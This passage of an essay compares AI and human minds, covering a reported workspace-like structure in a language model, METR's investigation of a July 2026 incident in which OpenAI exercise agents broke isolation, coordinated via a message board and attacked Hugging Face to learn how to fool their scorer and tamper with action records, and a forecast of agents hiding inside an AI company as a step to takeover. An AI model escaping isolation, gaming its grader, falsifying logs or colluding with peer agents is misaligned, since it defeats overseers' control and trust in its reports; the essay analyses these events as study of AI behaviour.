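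The overlap could be smaller in AI that learns from instruments. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a network trained on these records can sort smells by patterns no human nose detects. Marks and colleagues also suggest that human-like characters might be little help with data from industrial sensors or genetics. A system that spent years learning from the vibrations of drills on Mercury would have many chances to form concepts of its own.

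### Something like a workspace

A finding from July 2026 suggests a likeness in cognitive architecture, the respect in which language models had seemed least human. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain work at once outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the other processes. People can report only the information in this workspace.

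Gurnee and colleagues found what they describe as a form of global workspace in a language model. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the method identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space. It takes up only a specific part of the network's activity, so a model, like a person, seems to have some contents it can report and much other processing it can't.

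Nobody built this structure in or copied it from a brain. The network may have picked it up from human text, but a simpler possible explanation is that any system with many processes running at once and a single stream of output needs some way to bring the relevant information together. If so, an AI that had never learned from people might also develop a workspace, much as Minsky expected unrelated minds to share arithmetic. Such an AI would be human-like in one feature of its architecture because that feature is useful.

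Reportability alone doesn't determine how close the likeness is. A method that searches for patterns tied to later words will find contents the model can put into words, so that part of the resemblance isn't surprising. Global workspace theory also requires limited capacity and broadcasting to many other processes, which are stricter tests. Content outside J-space may be an ordinary idea that the network isn't about to express, so it isn't necessarily alien.

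We also can't infer what an AI is trying to do from the fact that it has a workspace. A paperclip maximiser could use one to share information about steel among its parts.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented case so far of what agents trained on results do when left to themselves. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and they base their statements about what an agent believed or wanted on these records.

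OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on computer-security exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the right answer to any exercise without solving it, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers for full marks.

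Many agents also looked into tampering with the records of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

Some of what the agents wrote sounds very human. When one found the others, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An agent running low on its allowance of work passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and more of its allowance left, and the newcomer planned to thank it. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own chances, to learn something useful for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their allowance left and sometimes pressed them hard. One told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that the experiment could save hundreds of others.

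The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the research into cheating, and because of what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part. At least one refused, and the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes that agent's judgement that the activity was malicious.

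Pachocki adds that the agents did not manipulate people into helping them, although they did other things against the spirit of their training. This is the uneven generalisation he warns about. A person with a conscience might also keep one rule while breaking others, but would be less likely to treat tricking an employee as forbidden and breaking into the employee's company as acceptable.

It is harder to say whether the agents' motives were human-like. A student who cheats usually wants what the grade will bring, such as a job or a parent's approval. The agents had no known use for a pass once the exercise was over, yet some kept trying for days to earn one on an impossible task. In this respect they were more like a system built to maximise a score than like an ambitious person. But some agents also gave up their own score to help others, which a pure score-maximiser wouldn't do.

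The most human-like part is how the agents helped one another. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says that the agents pressured one another "in a very human way". A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system might have been trying very hard to complete its task and communication was useful for that. This explains much of the cooperation, but not why some agents, according to Cotra, helped when it didn't benefit their own task. Still, an agent with no score left to lose gave up little by helping.

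The inclination could have several sources. The agents may have picked it up from human writing, which is full of comrades who make sacrifices for a group. Training may also have rewarded it, since agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Or copies of the same model may treat one another's success as their own, whereas humans have never had copies of themselves. Being copies may also explain why the agents often understood messages that seem to an outsider to leave out too much. METR was not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions that METR wants investigators to pursue, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour. It would help to know whether the agents would aid one another with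 no score at stake.

The agents' willingness to end their own runs is less human-like. It also fits poorly with the prediction that almost any goal-seeking system will protect itself, although there is an exception to that prediction when a copy will carry on. Pierucci and colleagues warn that a word like "altruism" or "deception" may describe what a model does without matching anything in the network that caused it. The records are also imperfect evidence, because the investigators had so much material that they left a lot of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

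On this evidence, the agents had human-like manners and many human-like concepts, including that of doing wrong. But their central aim came from the exercise and would mean little to a person. If that is typical, training on results can change a system's aims well before it changes how the system talks.

### Eight hours and thirty-one years

OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on how much of its own research its agents do. In mid-August, agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to Kahn. His article presents this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI called it "effort", some of which could have been wasted. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to expand or release. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

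More than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. The published schedule for dismantling Mercury is 31 years, or about 34,000 eight-hour periods. If someone had to step in during half of them, one continuous line of work would need about 17,000 interventions, or three every two days. One supervisor could manage that, but a hundred thousand parallel lines would need about 150,000 interventions a day, with a delay of several minutes on every radio message. The estimate favors the agents because it leaves out failed tasks and doesn't account for mistakes that destroy equipment such as launchers, which are rare in software research.

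The Hugging Face incident suggests that a group of AI agents may be able to sustain a project even when no single agent keeps it going. Agents handed their work on to others, divided it up and invented rules for sharing equipment, so the aim outlasted many of the agents that had pursued it. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Planetary engineering would require the same continuity of effort on a far larger scale.

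It also made the kind of mistake that ruins engineering projects, when hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. An organisation of this sort might put as much effort into digging a mine in the wrong place. The agents did not find a general way round the supposed check during the period METR studied, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

Cotra considers the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which she imagines starting with agents gaining control of an AI company from within. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to hide a lasting presence inside such a company. This is one investigator's personal forecast, and one of her readers doubted that most of the ways to take over could be available so soon. Even if she is right, controlling a company's computers would not give the agents control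 of rockets and mines. In her scenario, the AI gains hard power later, after governments and armies depend on it.

AI is further behind in physical work. Kahn notes that AI models increasingly help control robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories, but these are places where people can clear a jam or replace a broken arm. Humanoid robots are still scarce, and even fast estimates of how quickly industry could copy itself start from factories that can already run without people. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. It could speed up the design of a self-copying factory, but people or machines would still have to build the first one.
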